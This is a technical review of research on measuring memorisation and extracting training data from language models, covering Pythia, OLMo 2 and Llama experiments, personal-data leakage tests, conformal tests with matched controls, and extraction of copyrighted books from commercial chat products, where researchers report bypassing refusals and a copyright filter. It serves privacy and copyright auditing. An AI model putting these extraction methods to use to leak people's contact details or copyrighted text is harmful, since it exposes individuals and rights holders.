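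Chen and Shokri took 1,000 training passages from each of seven parts of the Pile, with prefixes of more than 100 tokens and suffixes of ten. On average, Pythia 6.9B needed no corrections for 10.5 per cent of the suffixes, one for 8.2 per cent and two for 10.6 per cent. They call every suffix that needs a correction partially memorised, which seems too broad. A competent model's top prediction is often right in text it has never seen, so a suffix that needs five corrections may not be memorised.

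At each step, membership decoding takes the 20 most probable tokens and compares their probabilities under the target model with those under a small reference model, Pythia 70M, which has memorised less. With the paper's default setting, the score of a token v is

score(v) = 2 P_target(v) / (1.5 P_reference(v) + 0.5)

The method picks the token with the highest score. The table gives an invented example.

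| Token | Target model | Reference model | Plain ratio | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common word | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| True token | 0.35 | 0.02 | 17.5 | 1.32 |
| Odd word | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.004 |

Greedy decoding picks the common word, while the plain ratio picks the odd word because dividing by a tiny probability makes the score huge. The constant 0.5 in the denominator prevents this, and the true token scores highest. In the experiments, the plain ratio extracted almost nothing.

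Averaged over the seven parts of the Pile, membership decoding on Pythia 6.9B extracted 9.1 per cent of the suffixes that needed one correction and 0.2 per cent of those that needed two. Greedy decoding cannot extract any of these. However, membership decoding extracted only 87.1 per cent of the suffixes that needed no correction, all of which greedy decoding gets right.

Membership decoding extracts some suffixes that greedy decoding misses, but it misses about as many that greedy decoding extracts. On code from GitHub, where memorisation was highest, greedy decoding extracted 44.2 per cent of all suffixes, and Chen and Shokri's figures imply about 43.7 per cent for membership decoding. A tester could run both and gain about two percentage points on GitHub, but would then need to decide which output to trust whenever they differed.

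A test on single tokens shows why corrections are hard. Where greedy decoding failed, the true token was usually among the top 20, but the membership score ranked it first less than 10 per cent of the time. The method also needs a reference model that uses the same tokens, and it does not work on services that return only text, because it needs token probabilities.

### Extraction from individual documents

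Averages such as AUROC can hide a small number of badly exposed documents. Suppose a score ranks 5 per cent of training documents above all new text and ranks the other 95 per cent no better than chance. Its AUROC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5 per cent, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even though the model may reproduce every document in that 5 per cent.

Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, looked for such documents directly, testing 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. Maricato gave Pythia models the text just before the address or number and drew 32 samples at temperature 1, then repeated the test with an unrelated prefix as a control. A document counted as leaked only if the exact address or number appeared after its own prefix and not after the unrelated one.

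By this standard, Pythia 6.9B leaked 83 of the 500 documents, or 16.6 per cent. The rate was 21.3 per cent for email addresses and 9.5 per cent for phone numbers. It was 35.8 per cent when the prefix was code or similar text and 12.1 per cent when it was prose. Smaller models leaked less, down to 5.6 per cent for the 410-million-parameter version.

The control excludes addresses that the model produces regardless of context, but not those it could work out from the prefix. If the prefix gives someone's name and employer, a model might guess the address without having memorised it, and it would not make that guess from an unrelated prefix. Some of the 83 cases may be such guesses.

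The same sort of sampling was almost useless as a membership test. On separate sets of Pile training and test documents, a classifier that used only the words had an AUROC of 64.6 per cent. Adding a measure of how much of the true continuation appeared in the samples raised this by 0.9 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. On code, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's samples recovered 71 per cent of the short word sequences in training continuations and 27 per cent of those in test continuations. On prose, the difference between training and test was close to zero.

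Deduplication did not measurably reduce the leaks. The standard Pythia 2.8B leaked 12.8 per cent of the 500 documents and the version trained on deduplicated data leaked 14.0 per cent, a difference well within chance. This seems to conflict with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that deduplication greatly reduced how much training text a model generated. But the deduplicated Pythia made about one and a half passes over its smaller dataset to reach the same amount of training, which may have offset the benefit. The sample was also too small to detect a reduction of a few percentage points.

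## Counting repeated attempts on Pythia

The greedy prefix test gives a model one attempt at each passage and records whether it succeeds. Most users get sampled output instead and can send the same prompt again. Hayes and colleagues therefore measured how many attempts it takes to extract a suffix, mostly using Pythia models and passages from the Pile.

One of their passages shows what the greedy test can miss. After the 50-token prefix, Pythia 12B ranks the true token first for the first 36 tokens of the suffix. It ranks the 37th true token second, so greedy decoding picks a different token and never returns to the original text. The remaining 13 true tokens rank first if the text before them is correct. With top-k sampling at k = 40 and temperature 1, the model produces the whole suffix with probability 16.2 per cent, or about once in six samples. A token ranked second has a probability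 of at most 0.5, so the probabilities of the other 49 tokens must average at least 0.977.

Hayes and colleagues give four more examples from Wikipedia, with probabilities between 7.5 and 14.9 per cent. Not all are good evidence of memorisation. In an article about a Japanese handball player, greedy decoding produced "1984 Summer Olympics" where the article has 1988, and sampling produced the true suffix 9.09 per cent of the time. The rest of that suffix is a standard list of Wikipedia categories, so a model that had learned the format might only have needed to get the year right by chance.

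### The formula for attempts

Let p_z be the extraction probability of a passage z, the chance that one sampled output equals the true suffix. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p_z, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the chance of at least one success in n attempts is p or more:

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p

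This means that (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p_z), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of attempts:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

For the Pythia passage, p_z is 0.162, so a user needs 1 / 0.162, or about 6, attempts on average. For a 90 per cent chance of success, the user needs log 0.1 / log 0.838 = 13.03, which rounds up to 14 attempts.

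If p_z is 0.001, the suffix first appears after an average of 1,000 attempts, and a 90 per cent chance of seeing it at least once requires 2,302. A user who stops after 1,000 attempts has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it.

| Extraction probability | Average attempts | For a 10% chance | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99.9% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.162 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 40 |
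| 0.01 | 100 | 11 | 69 | 230 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 106 | 693 | 2,302 | 6,905 |

The definition has two parameters, n and p, but each choice of them sets a single threshold on p_z. For example, a 90 per cent chance of extraction within 22 attempts and a 10 per cent chance in one attempt both require a p_z of about 0.1. A reported rate for some n and p is therefore the share of passages whose p_z is above that threshold.

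### Teacher forcing

The probability given earlier for the *Great Gatsby* suffix came from one pass over the true text, with no sampling. This method is called teacher forcing, because the tester feeds the model the true passage instead of letting it continue from its own output. At each position, the tester applies the decoding settings to the model's next-token probabilities and looks up the true token, then multiplies the results over the suffix. If a three-token suffix has probabilities of 0.98, 0.40 and 0.95, for example, p_z is 0.37. (In practice, software adds logarithms, because a product of many small numbers can become too small for the computer to store.)

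The tester can reuse the same pass for other temperatures or values of k, and for other ways of dividing the passage into prefix and suffix. The pass also shows whether greedy decoding would succeed, which requires every true token to rank first. No calculation for near-verbatim matches takes as little computation, because with a vocabulary of 32,000, a 50-token suffix has about 1.6 million variants that differ by just one token.

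Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation by drawing 1,000 samples from Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The chances of extraction estimated from the samples matched those from the formula. However, 1,000 samples per passage are too few to test very small probabilities well, because a suffix with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be missing from 99 out of 100 such sets.

### How far greedy rates fall short

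Hayes and colleagues used 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile for their main experiments, with 50-token prefixes and suffixes and top-k sampling at k = 40. The table compares the greedy extraction rate with the results of repeated sampling. The fourth column and the figure of 57 attempts for the 2.8-billion-parameter model come from the formula.

| Model | Greedy rate (%) | Attempts needed to match it at p = 0.9 | Equivalent p_z (%) | Rate with unlimited attempts (%) |
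| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 0.76 | 150 | 1.5 | – |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3 | 57 | 4.0 | 9.04 |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07 | 40 | 5.6 | 16.07 |

For Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracts about 1.3 per cent of the suffixes, and about the same share have an extraction probability of at least 4 per cent per sampled attempt. If a suffix counts as extracted when it has at least an even chance of appearing in one or more attempts, sampling matches the greedy rate after about 17 attempts. If the required chance is 99.9 per cent, it takes about 169. The greedy rate overestimates what can be extracted with fewer attempts and underestimates what can be extracted with more.

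The last column makes the underestimate look worse than it is. With unlimited attempts, every suffix with a non-zero probability eventually appears, whether or not the model has memorised it. The 9.04 per cent is therefore the share of suffixes whose tokens all fall within the model's top 40. Without truncation, every suffix would have a non-zero probability, and the figure would be 100 per cent. A more useful figure for the same model is 4.4 per cent, the share of suffixes with a 90 per cent chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts. That is more than three times the greedy rate.

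Larger Pythia models had higher rates on Enron at every n and p. Hayes and colleagues also found a wider gap between the greedy and maximum rates for Pythia 12B (13.0 percentage points) than for Pythia 2.8B (7.7 points), although the ratio of maximum to greedy was lower, at 5.2 compared with 7.0. On code from GitHub, Pythia 12B again had the highest rates, but Pythia 6.9B had lower rates than Pythia 2.8B. Rates were generally higher on code than on Enron emails, and lower on Wikipedia.

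To test the effect of repetition, the researchers used phone numbers that occur more than once in the Pile as suffixes and the text before them as prefixes. The greedy and sampled rates for Pythia 2.8B both rose with the number of copies, and the gap between them widened. A greedy audit therefore underestimates the risk most for the phone numbers repeated most often in the training data.

The choice of test can change which of two models looks safer. Pythia 1B has a higher greedy rate on Enron than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but with top-k sampling GPT-Neo has the higher rate for every number of attempts. The ranking also depends on the sampling settings, because at a low enough temperature sampling behaves like greedy decoding, and Pythia would again have the higher rate.

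*PrivacyGuard*, Meta's auditing software, includes both the greedy test and the (n, p) measure. Its developers ran them on Pythia 12B with 10,000 Enron emails that they selected themselves. The greedy rate was 4.5 per cent, about one and a half times the 3.07 per cent that Hayes and colleagues measured with the same model and collection. The developers warn that Hayes and colleagues do not fully describe how they filtered the emails. The choice of emails can therefore matter almost as much as the decoding method. With top-k sampling, 6.8 per cent of the suffixes had an extraction probability above 1 per cent, but only 1.4 per cent had one above 50 per cent.

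### The best settings depend on the number of attempts

In the bag-of-tricks experiments, low temperatures and moderate truncation did best because each prefix got only one final answer. Looser settings catch up when the tester makes many attempts and counts any success. With a single attempt at p = 0.1, Hayes and colleagues extracted about 1.5 per cent of the Enron suffixes from Pythia 2.8B using k = 2, but less than the greedy rate of 1.3 per cent using k = 40 or k = 80. As the number of attempts grew, the larger values of k yielded more extractions than either greedy decoding or k = 2.

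Suppose one true token ranks third, with a probability of 0.05, and the other true tokens in the suffix are almost certain. The model can never produce the suffix with k = 2, but with k = 40 it does so in about one sample out of twenty, so 45 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of producing it at least once. For a suffix whose tokens all rank first or second, k = 2 is better, because it removes all lower-ranked tokens and so makes each true token more probable.

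Nucleus sampling and temperature follow the same pattern: higher values extract less at first and more after many attempts. This doesn't always hold, because a higher value makes some suffixes more likely and others less likely. An auditor who doesn't know which settings users will choose can compute the extraction rate for several settings from the same model outputs.

### Does random sampling work against extraction?

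Carlini and colleagues left random sampling out of their 2022 experiments with the greedy prefix test because they wanted to find as much memorised text as possible. Earlier work had found that randomly sampled text contains more new word sequences, and they considered their goal "antithetical" to such linguistic novelty.

For a single attempt, the evidence supports them. In the tests with *PrivacyGuard*, greedy output contained the true suffix for 4.9 per cent of the Enron emails, compared with 2.0 per cent for one sampled output. (These figures ignore differences in white space, which is why the greedy one is slightly higher than 4.5.)

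The objection is weaker when the user can try again. A greedy query gives the same output every time, but each new sample is another chance to produce the suffix. People also tend to get sampled output. A late success can do as much harm as an early one if the user can check the result elsewhere.

Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion shortly afterwards. They tested Llama and OPT models on five sets of passages, including the 15,000 from Google's extraction challenge. They counted a passage as leaked after X attempts if its extraction probability was above 1/X, which gives it roughly a two-in-three chance of appearing in those attempts. By this standard, random sampling overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 81 attempts, and within about 20 in all but one case. With 30 attempts per passage, the usual one-attempt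 rate understated leakage by a factor of up to 2.14.

Tiwari and Suh also looked at passages individually. Average extraction rises with model size, but 27 to 40 per cent of passages, depending on the set, were most likely to be extracted from a medium-sized OPT model rather than the largest one compared, which has 13 billion parameters. Similarly, about a third of the 50-token suffixes were easiest to extract with a prefix of intermediate length. These shares probably include many passages that no model had memorised and whose extraction probability was negligible in every case. Still, a developer worried about a particular document cannot assume that a smaller model or a shorter prompt makes it safer.

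### Choosing n and p

Hayes and colleagues do not recommend particular values of n and p, because the acceptable risk depends on the text. A developer might release a model that is likely to reproduce a stock phrase within a few attempts, but not one that does the same with someone's phone number. For personal data, they suggest a low p, so that even a small chance of a leak counts. They also suggest basing n on how many queries an attacker can make, and using rate limits to keep attackers from making enough queries to extract the text.

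For example, an auditor might flag a stock phrase only if it has at least a 90 per cent chance of appearing within 10 attempts, which requires an extraction probability of at least 21 per cent per attempt. The auditor might flag a phone number if it has at least a 10 per cent chance of appearing within 10,000 attempts, which requires a probability of only about 1 in 95,000 per attempt.

Under such a strict standard, an auditor can flag a short suffix that the model has not memorised. If the prefix or common knowledge gives away all but the last four digits of a phone number, a model that guesses those digits at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. A phone number audit therefore needs a comparison with numbers that were not in the training data.

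The number of targets also matters. If each of 1,000 phone numbers has a 10 per cent chance of leaking within a given number of attempts, an attacker who makes that many attempts on each can expect to obtain about 100 of them. Rate limits offer only partial protection, because an attacker may have several accounts, and they do not apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

For copyrighted text, the threshold for evidence and the threshold for practical risk may differ. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* counts a 50-token suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.001, but notes that the practical risk may be small if producing one copy takes thousands of prompts. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹, which would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 per cent chance of appearing.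 At a thousand queries a second, those attempts would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They therefore propose calling a memorised sequence extractable only if it is almost certain to appear within a realistic budget, for example 100,000 queries.

Allowing many attempts also gives the model more chances to produce text it has not memorised. Hayes and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B with 10,000 emails from a collection for testing spam filters, which they treated as unseen text. With p = 0.9 and 500,000 attempts, the rate was 0.3 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for the Enron emails. With p = 0.1, the rate for the unseen emails stayed close to zero up to 50,000 attempts. The difference suggests that most of the Enron matches come from memorisation. However, the two collections contain different kinds of email, and some of the difference may arise because Enron's office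 messages are easier to predict.

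## Comparison with text the model never saw

A model can output a training passage that it has not memorised. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training document that states the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that can multiply may produce all 31 digits without having memorised the document. A model can also copy a passage from the prompt, as OLMo 2 did when researchers asked it to repeat Wikipedia openings. It can also continue a simple pattern. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the nonsense phrase "green pizza telescope" over and over, it assigned a high probability to further repetitions.

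Earlier researchers handled these cases separately. The GPT-2 study, for example, excluded prompts that ask for repetition and used zlib to filter out loops. Cooper and colleagues propose one method for all of them: run the same procedure on matched controls, which are comparable texts the model cannot have seen. If copying or predictability explains a passage's high probability, the controls should have high probabilities too. Hayes and colleagues had already compared Enron emails with emails from another collection, but only as an informal check. Cooper and colleagues use the controls to decide how high a probability must be before it counts as evidence.

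### The conformal test

For passages sampled from a larger collection, the comparison takes the form of a conformal test, a statistical test that relies only on how scores rank. Here is how it works with 99 controls and a false-positive target of 5 per cent:

1. Before looking at any scores, fix the model, the prompts, the decoding settings and the method of scoring. The score is usually the probability of the true suffix after its prefix.
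2. Score all 99 controls.
3. Multiply the target by the number of controls plus one, and round down. Here that gives 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the fifth-highest control score is the threshold.
4. Score the passage in the same way. If it scores above the threshold, claim that the model has memorised it. If it ties with the threshold or falls below it, make no claim.

If the model never saw the passage, and the passage resembles the controls in everything that affects the score, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It must be in the top five to score above the fifth-highest control, so the probability of doing so is 5 per cent. This holds whatever the distribution of scores.

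The test can also give a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

If two of the 99 controls match or beat the passage, p is 0.03. The smallest possible value is 0.01, so a tester who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999 controls.

The 5 per cent false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. An unlucky set can put the threshold too low. With 99 controls, about one set in 40 would give an actual rate above 10 per cent. Larger sets are more reliable. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1 per cent, the actual rate is at most 0.18 per cent for 95 per cent of sets. The target also applies to each passage separately, so someone who tests 1,000 unseen passages at 5 per cent should expect about 50 false claims.

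### What the controls must match

The tester must choose control passages by the same rule as the passages under test, matching them in source type, format and length. The controls must also be absent from the model's training data. Testers usually use text from after the training cutoff, but it often quotes older text. Cooper and colleagues count near-duplicates as training text, because a model trained on a copy of a notice with a different date has still been trained on the rest of its wording.

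Badly chosen controls can cause errors in either direction. If the controls are harder to predict than the passages under test, the threshold will be too low and the test will produce too many false claims of memorisation. If some controls are really training text, they can push the threshold up and make the test miss real memorisation. Sometimes no close match exists. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a tester would have to use other detective fiction and report that the match is loose.

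A passage that fails the test may still be memorised. The model might reproduce it given a different prompt, or its wording may be so predictable that unseen text scores just as high. The test limits false positives but doesn't show how many memorised passages it misses.

### Ten tokens against fifty

OLMo 2 suits this kind of experiment because its training data is public. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from 2024 entries. They gave the 32-billion-parameter base model a 50-token prefix from each and tested suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens.

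With greedy decoding, the model either reproduces a suffix or does not, so the tester cannot choose a target false-positive rate. The controls give a false-positive floor, calculated by adding one to the number of controls reproduced and dividing by 5,001. For 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 91 controls, so the floor was 1.84 per cent. It reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction would be expected from unseen text. Several published studies count matches of 10 tokens or fewer as extraction without testing controls.

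For 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 37 of the training passages (0.74 per cent), against a baseline of 0.04 per cent. That baseline comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

The researchers also calculated exact probabilities under top-k sampling with k = 40, which let them set a target false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. With 5,000 controls, the threshold is again the fifth-highest control score. The last row of the table gives the share of training passages above the threshold, minus the false-positive rate.

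| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training passages reproduced, greedy (%) | 7.54 | 0.74 |
| False-positive floor, greedy (%) | 1.84 | 0.04 |
| Probability threshold at the 0.1% target | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Memorised, after subtracting false positives (%) | 1.06 | 2.64 |

The longer suffixes have a lower raw rate but provide more evidence of memorisation. The model correctly guesses the next ten tokens of an unseen entry so often that a ten-token suffix needs a probability of 95 per cent to stand out. It almost never guesses the next 50 correctly, so a 50-token suffix needs a probability of only about 1 in 110,000.

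A search found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. The figures above include these 12, which makes the 50-token results too low. The effect is largest at the strictest level that 5,000 controls allow, about 0.02 per cent, where the single highest-scoring control sets the threshold. Removing the 12 raised the estimated share of memorised passages at that level from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent.

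Matched controls also help when comparing models, because larger models predict unseen text better too. Cooper and colleagues compared three sizes of OLMo 2 on 50-token suffixes, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation and excluding the 12 contaminated controls. At a target of 0.1 per cent, the estimates were 2.74 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.68 for the 13-billion and 3.70 for the 32-billion, with the last two too close to separate. At a looser target of 10 per cent, the estimates rose with size, from 15.8 to 19.8 to 23.2 per cent. Larger models therefore seem to memorise more, even after allowing for their better prediction of unseen text.

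### Matching a book with a later book

Rights holders usually care about one particular book. Cooper and colleagues took four books from Books3, a collection in Llama's training data, and paired each with a book the same author published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. For example, they paired Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with *The Secret of Secrets* and Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then scored every overlapping 50-token suffix in each book and measured coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one suffix that scored above the threshold.

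The threshold is the highest score in the control book, rounded up to the next power of ten. This comparison has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because overlapping passages from one book are not independent draws from a larger population.

One famous quotation in the control book could therefore ruin the comparison. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and also quotes *The Hunger Games*. The researchers checked the highest-scoring control passages one by one, using Claude to search the web for earlier sources. They removed a passage only after a person confirmed that it came from an older text, and removed nothing from the training books.

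The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The last column shows how much of each book remains if the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

| Training book | Threshold | Coverage (%) | Coverage at the higher threshold (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5 | 55.6 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3 | 46.4 |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3 | 28.4 |
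| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | – |

Although a probability of 10⁻²¹ looks tiny, over 50 tokens it averages about 0.38 per token, and no passage of Brown's own prose in the newer novel exceeded that. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, but only one of its passages scored above the threshold, so a book doesn't score high just because it is older than the control.

The control book is still an imperfect match for *The Da Vinci Code*. Reviews and summaries of a famous novel may help a model predict its text even if the model hasn't memorised the sentences, and a new novel lacks this advantage, even if it belongs to the same series. Raising the average probability per token from 0.38 to 0.48 makes a 50-token passage about 100,000 times as probable, so even a small advantage could explain some of the passages near the threshold. It is less likely to explain most of the 68.5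 per cent, because the threshold is the control book's best score, not its typical one.

### Memorised but not extractable

Most of the text that Llama has memorised from *The Da Vinci Code* is unlikely to be extracted within a realistic number of queries. Cooper and colleagues propose counting a passage as extractable only if it clears the matched threshold and fits the query budget described earlier. To have a 95 per cent chance of being extracted within 100,000 queries, a passage needs a probability of about 1 in 33,000 per query. Passages that meet both conditions word for word cover 12.3 per cent of the book, compared with 68.5 per cent for the first condition alone. Allowing up to five token edits raises the extractable share to 18.7 per cent.

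The figure of 100,000 queries is a judgement about what is realistic, and a tester can use the same computing power in other ways. A form of beam search that used about as much computing power as drawing 20 samples per passage recovered exact text covering 10.4 per cent of the book. This included 1.8 per cent that random sampling would probably not produce in 100,000 attempts.

### The dispute over extraction as evidence

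Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, think the greedy prefix test is too easy to evade. A developer can instruct a chat model not to give famous quotations, and the model will then appear not to have memorised them even though its weights are unchanged. They instead search for the shortest prompt of any kind that makes the model output a given text under greedy decoding. Their measure is the adversarial compression ratio:

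ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

A ratio above 1 counts as memorisation. For example, a 4-token prompt that produces a 12-token line from *Hamlet* gives a ratio of 3. The reasoning is that a prompt this short cannot contain the whole line, so the model's weights must supply the rest. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that a short instruction to count to 1,000 would also pass, but set such cases aside because they are mainly interested in creative works. They report that their search never compressed text from after the training period.

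Cooper and colleagues object that these checks used random strings and news sentences, which are poor matches for famous quotations, and ran on different models from the main results. When they tried the method on Llama 2 13B, a 14-token prompt produced ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line about missing all the shots you don't take, a ratio of 1.21. But a 22-token prompt also produced a 23-token remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained, a ratio of 1.05. The second prompt contained several words from the remark.

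This counterexample is weaker than it first appears. In 11 of 16 runs, prompts that the original software marked as successful did not produce the text, so Cooper and colleagues replaced the success rule. Their rule requires an average probability of 0.9 per token, which can mean only a 9 per cent chance of producing the whole 23-token remark. A ratio of 1.05 also barely passes, and Schwarzschild and colleagues allow for stricter thresholds. Running the search on many recent quotations would show how high the threshold needs to be.

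Morris and colleagues make the more basic objection that neither short prompts nor natural prefixes can separate memorisation from good prediction. They trained models from scratch on deduplicated 64-token web passages, then tested greedy completion on the training passages and on 10,000 unseen ones. With very small training sets, the models completed every training passage from a 32-token prefix. As the training set grew, the completion rate fell until it nearly equalled the rate for unseen passages. They conclude that with enough deduplicated data, generalisation explains all successful extraction.

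Some researchers prefer to measure memorisation in bits, by how much further a model can compress a text than a reference model can. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the tested model gives it 2⁻⁶⁰, the tested model has memorised 40 bits of it. Measuring this doesn't require generating text, but the result still depends on settings such as temperature and top-k, because they change the probabilities.

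Morris and colleagues' extraction experiment compares training text with unseen text, so it supports using controls more than it supports giving up on extraction. It also applies only to training data without repeats. Real training sets contain many repeated passages, which models reproduce most often. Even without repeats, equal average extraction rates for training and unseen text can hide exceptions. One of their models, with 20 million parameters, reproduced an entire Japanese passage from a single token.

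Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it completed the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 per cent of the passages.

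Liu and colleagues then searched the original training data for text similar to a random sample of these passages, and found near-duplicates of every one. Many were templates, such as a genealogy site's page on the Irish McSweeney family, whose wording recurs on its pages for other surnames. A much stricter filter, which deleted any text sharing five consecutive tokens with the passages, removed about 31 per cent of the training data and cut the completion rate to about 1 per cent. The passages the model still completed were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-copy experiment with OLMo 2 1B, and found that many of the passages the model completed were software licences and other boilerplate.

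Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates are training text, so a model that completes the McSweeney page has memorised the template. They add that the unseen passages in Morris and colleagues' experiment may also include near-duplicates of training passages. This reply seems right for the deletion experiment, and the near-duplicates that Liu and colleagues found support it. Liu and colleagues mainly criticise the practice of using shared sequences of tokens to decide whether a text was in the training data. They also warn that unlearning may not prevent a model from producing a passage, since even a model retrained without the passage may still produce it.

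Their second experiment is harder to answer this way. They took recent texts that the models had almost certainly not seen, created up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each, and trained existing models further on them. Even when random tokens replaced half of the original tokens, a Qwen 2.5 model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original text word for word. Every corrupted version is more than a few edits from the original, so even a test that allows a few edits would not count the original as training text. However, the corrupted versions had to be built from the text itself, and Liu and colleagues found no ordinary web data with the same effect. Outside such deliberate cases, a long completion that clears a matched threshold is good evidence that the model trained on that text or a close variant, but it does not show which document the text came from.

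## Chat products and copyright courts

Most of the tests described so far use models whose weights anyone can download. Copyright lawsuits more often concern chat products such as ChatGPT, whose developers keep the training data secret and reveal few or no token probabilities. The output therefore has to serve as evidence both that the model was trained on a text and that it memorised it.

The greedy prefix test also works badly on these products. Developers tune chat models to answer a message instead of continuing it, so a model that has memorised an article may respond to its first paragraph with a comment. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as infeasible for this reason.

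The company's safeguards are another obstacle. In a brief filed against a group of book authors, OpenAI (2026) describes four safeguards. It removes duplicates from the training data, and it avoids training on an excerpt again until the model has been through the whole dataset. It then trains the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and it screens the output with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that quickly checks whether a sequence is probably on a list. The list covers only a subset of the training data, which OpenAI chose partly by testing internally for sequences that its models were prone to reproduce.

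Deduplication and the training changes reduce what the weights memorise. Refusals and filters only change what reaches the user.

### Matching output to the web

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, which automated the search for GPT-2's memorised text, also tested ChatGPT. The researchers did not have OpenAI's training data, so they compared ChatGPT's output with a large collection of web text that probably overlapped with it. They counted a string as extracted only if at least 50 consecutive tokens (about 38 words) matched exactly. The OLMo 2 controls showed that a match of this length is unlikely to be a coincidence. The prompts were unrelated to the output, so the model could not have copied it from them. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

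In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, a later version of this work, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial products after undoing the effects of their chat tuning. Any count made this way is a lower bound on how much training text the model output, because the search misses training text that is not in the comparison collection. The count also doesn't show how often models output memorised text in ordinary use, because the researchers designed their prompts to bring it out.

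### Books from four products

Ahmed and colleagues looked for much longer passages. In August and September 2025, they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 on thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States. They gave each product a short opening from the book, usually part of the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the continuation was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more without providing any more of the book's text.

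Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked directly. The researchers had to bypass safeguards to get Claude and GPT-4.1 to start, and to keep Gemini going when a copyright filter interrupted it.

Over a whole book, one changed word would fail an exact-match test. Ahmed and colleagues therefore measured near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that the output reproduces in long matching passages. They calculated it in four steps:

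1. Find the runs of words that appear in both the book and the output, in the same order.
2. Join neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, then discard any result shorter than 20 words.
3. Join what remains across gaps of up to ten words, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words, leaving out the gaps, and divide by the number of words in the book.

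The gaps must also be of similar length in both texts. Suppose the output matches a 10,000-word story in runs of 70 and 50 words, separated by one changed word, and in a run of 30 words that starts six words later. The first round joins the 70 and the 50, and the second adds the 30, for a passage of 150 matching words. If the only other match is an isolated run of 60 words, the method discards it, and the recall is 1.5 per cent. The measure also misses passages that the product outputs in the wrong order, so it tends to undercount.

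The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Product | Continued on direct request | Near-verbatim recall (%) | Longest passage (words) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 95.8 | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 76.8 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | Yes | 70.3 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 4.0 | 821 |

The researchers chose different settings for each product and mostly reported the run that extracted the most, so these figures do not rank the products. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0 per cent reflects where it stopped, not how much of the book it had memorised.

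*Harry Potter* is also an unusually favourable case. Most experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book, and extraction of Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War* failed at the first step on all four products. But Claude's output covered at least 94 per cent of four books, including *1984*, which is still in copyright in the United States.

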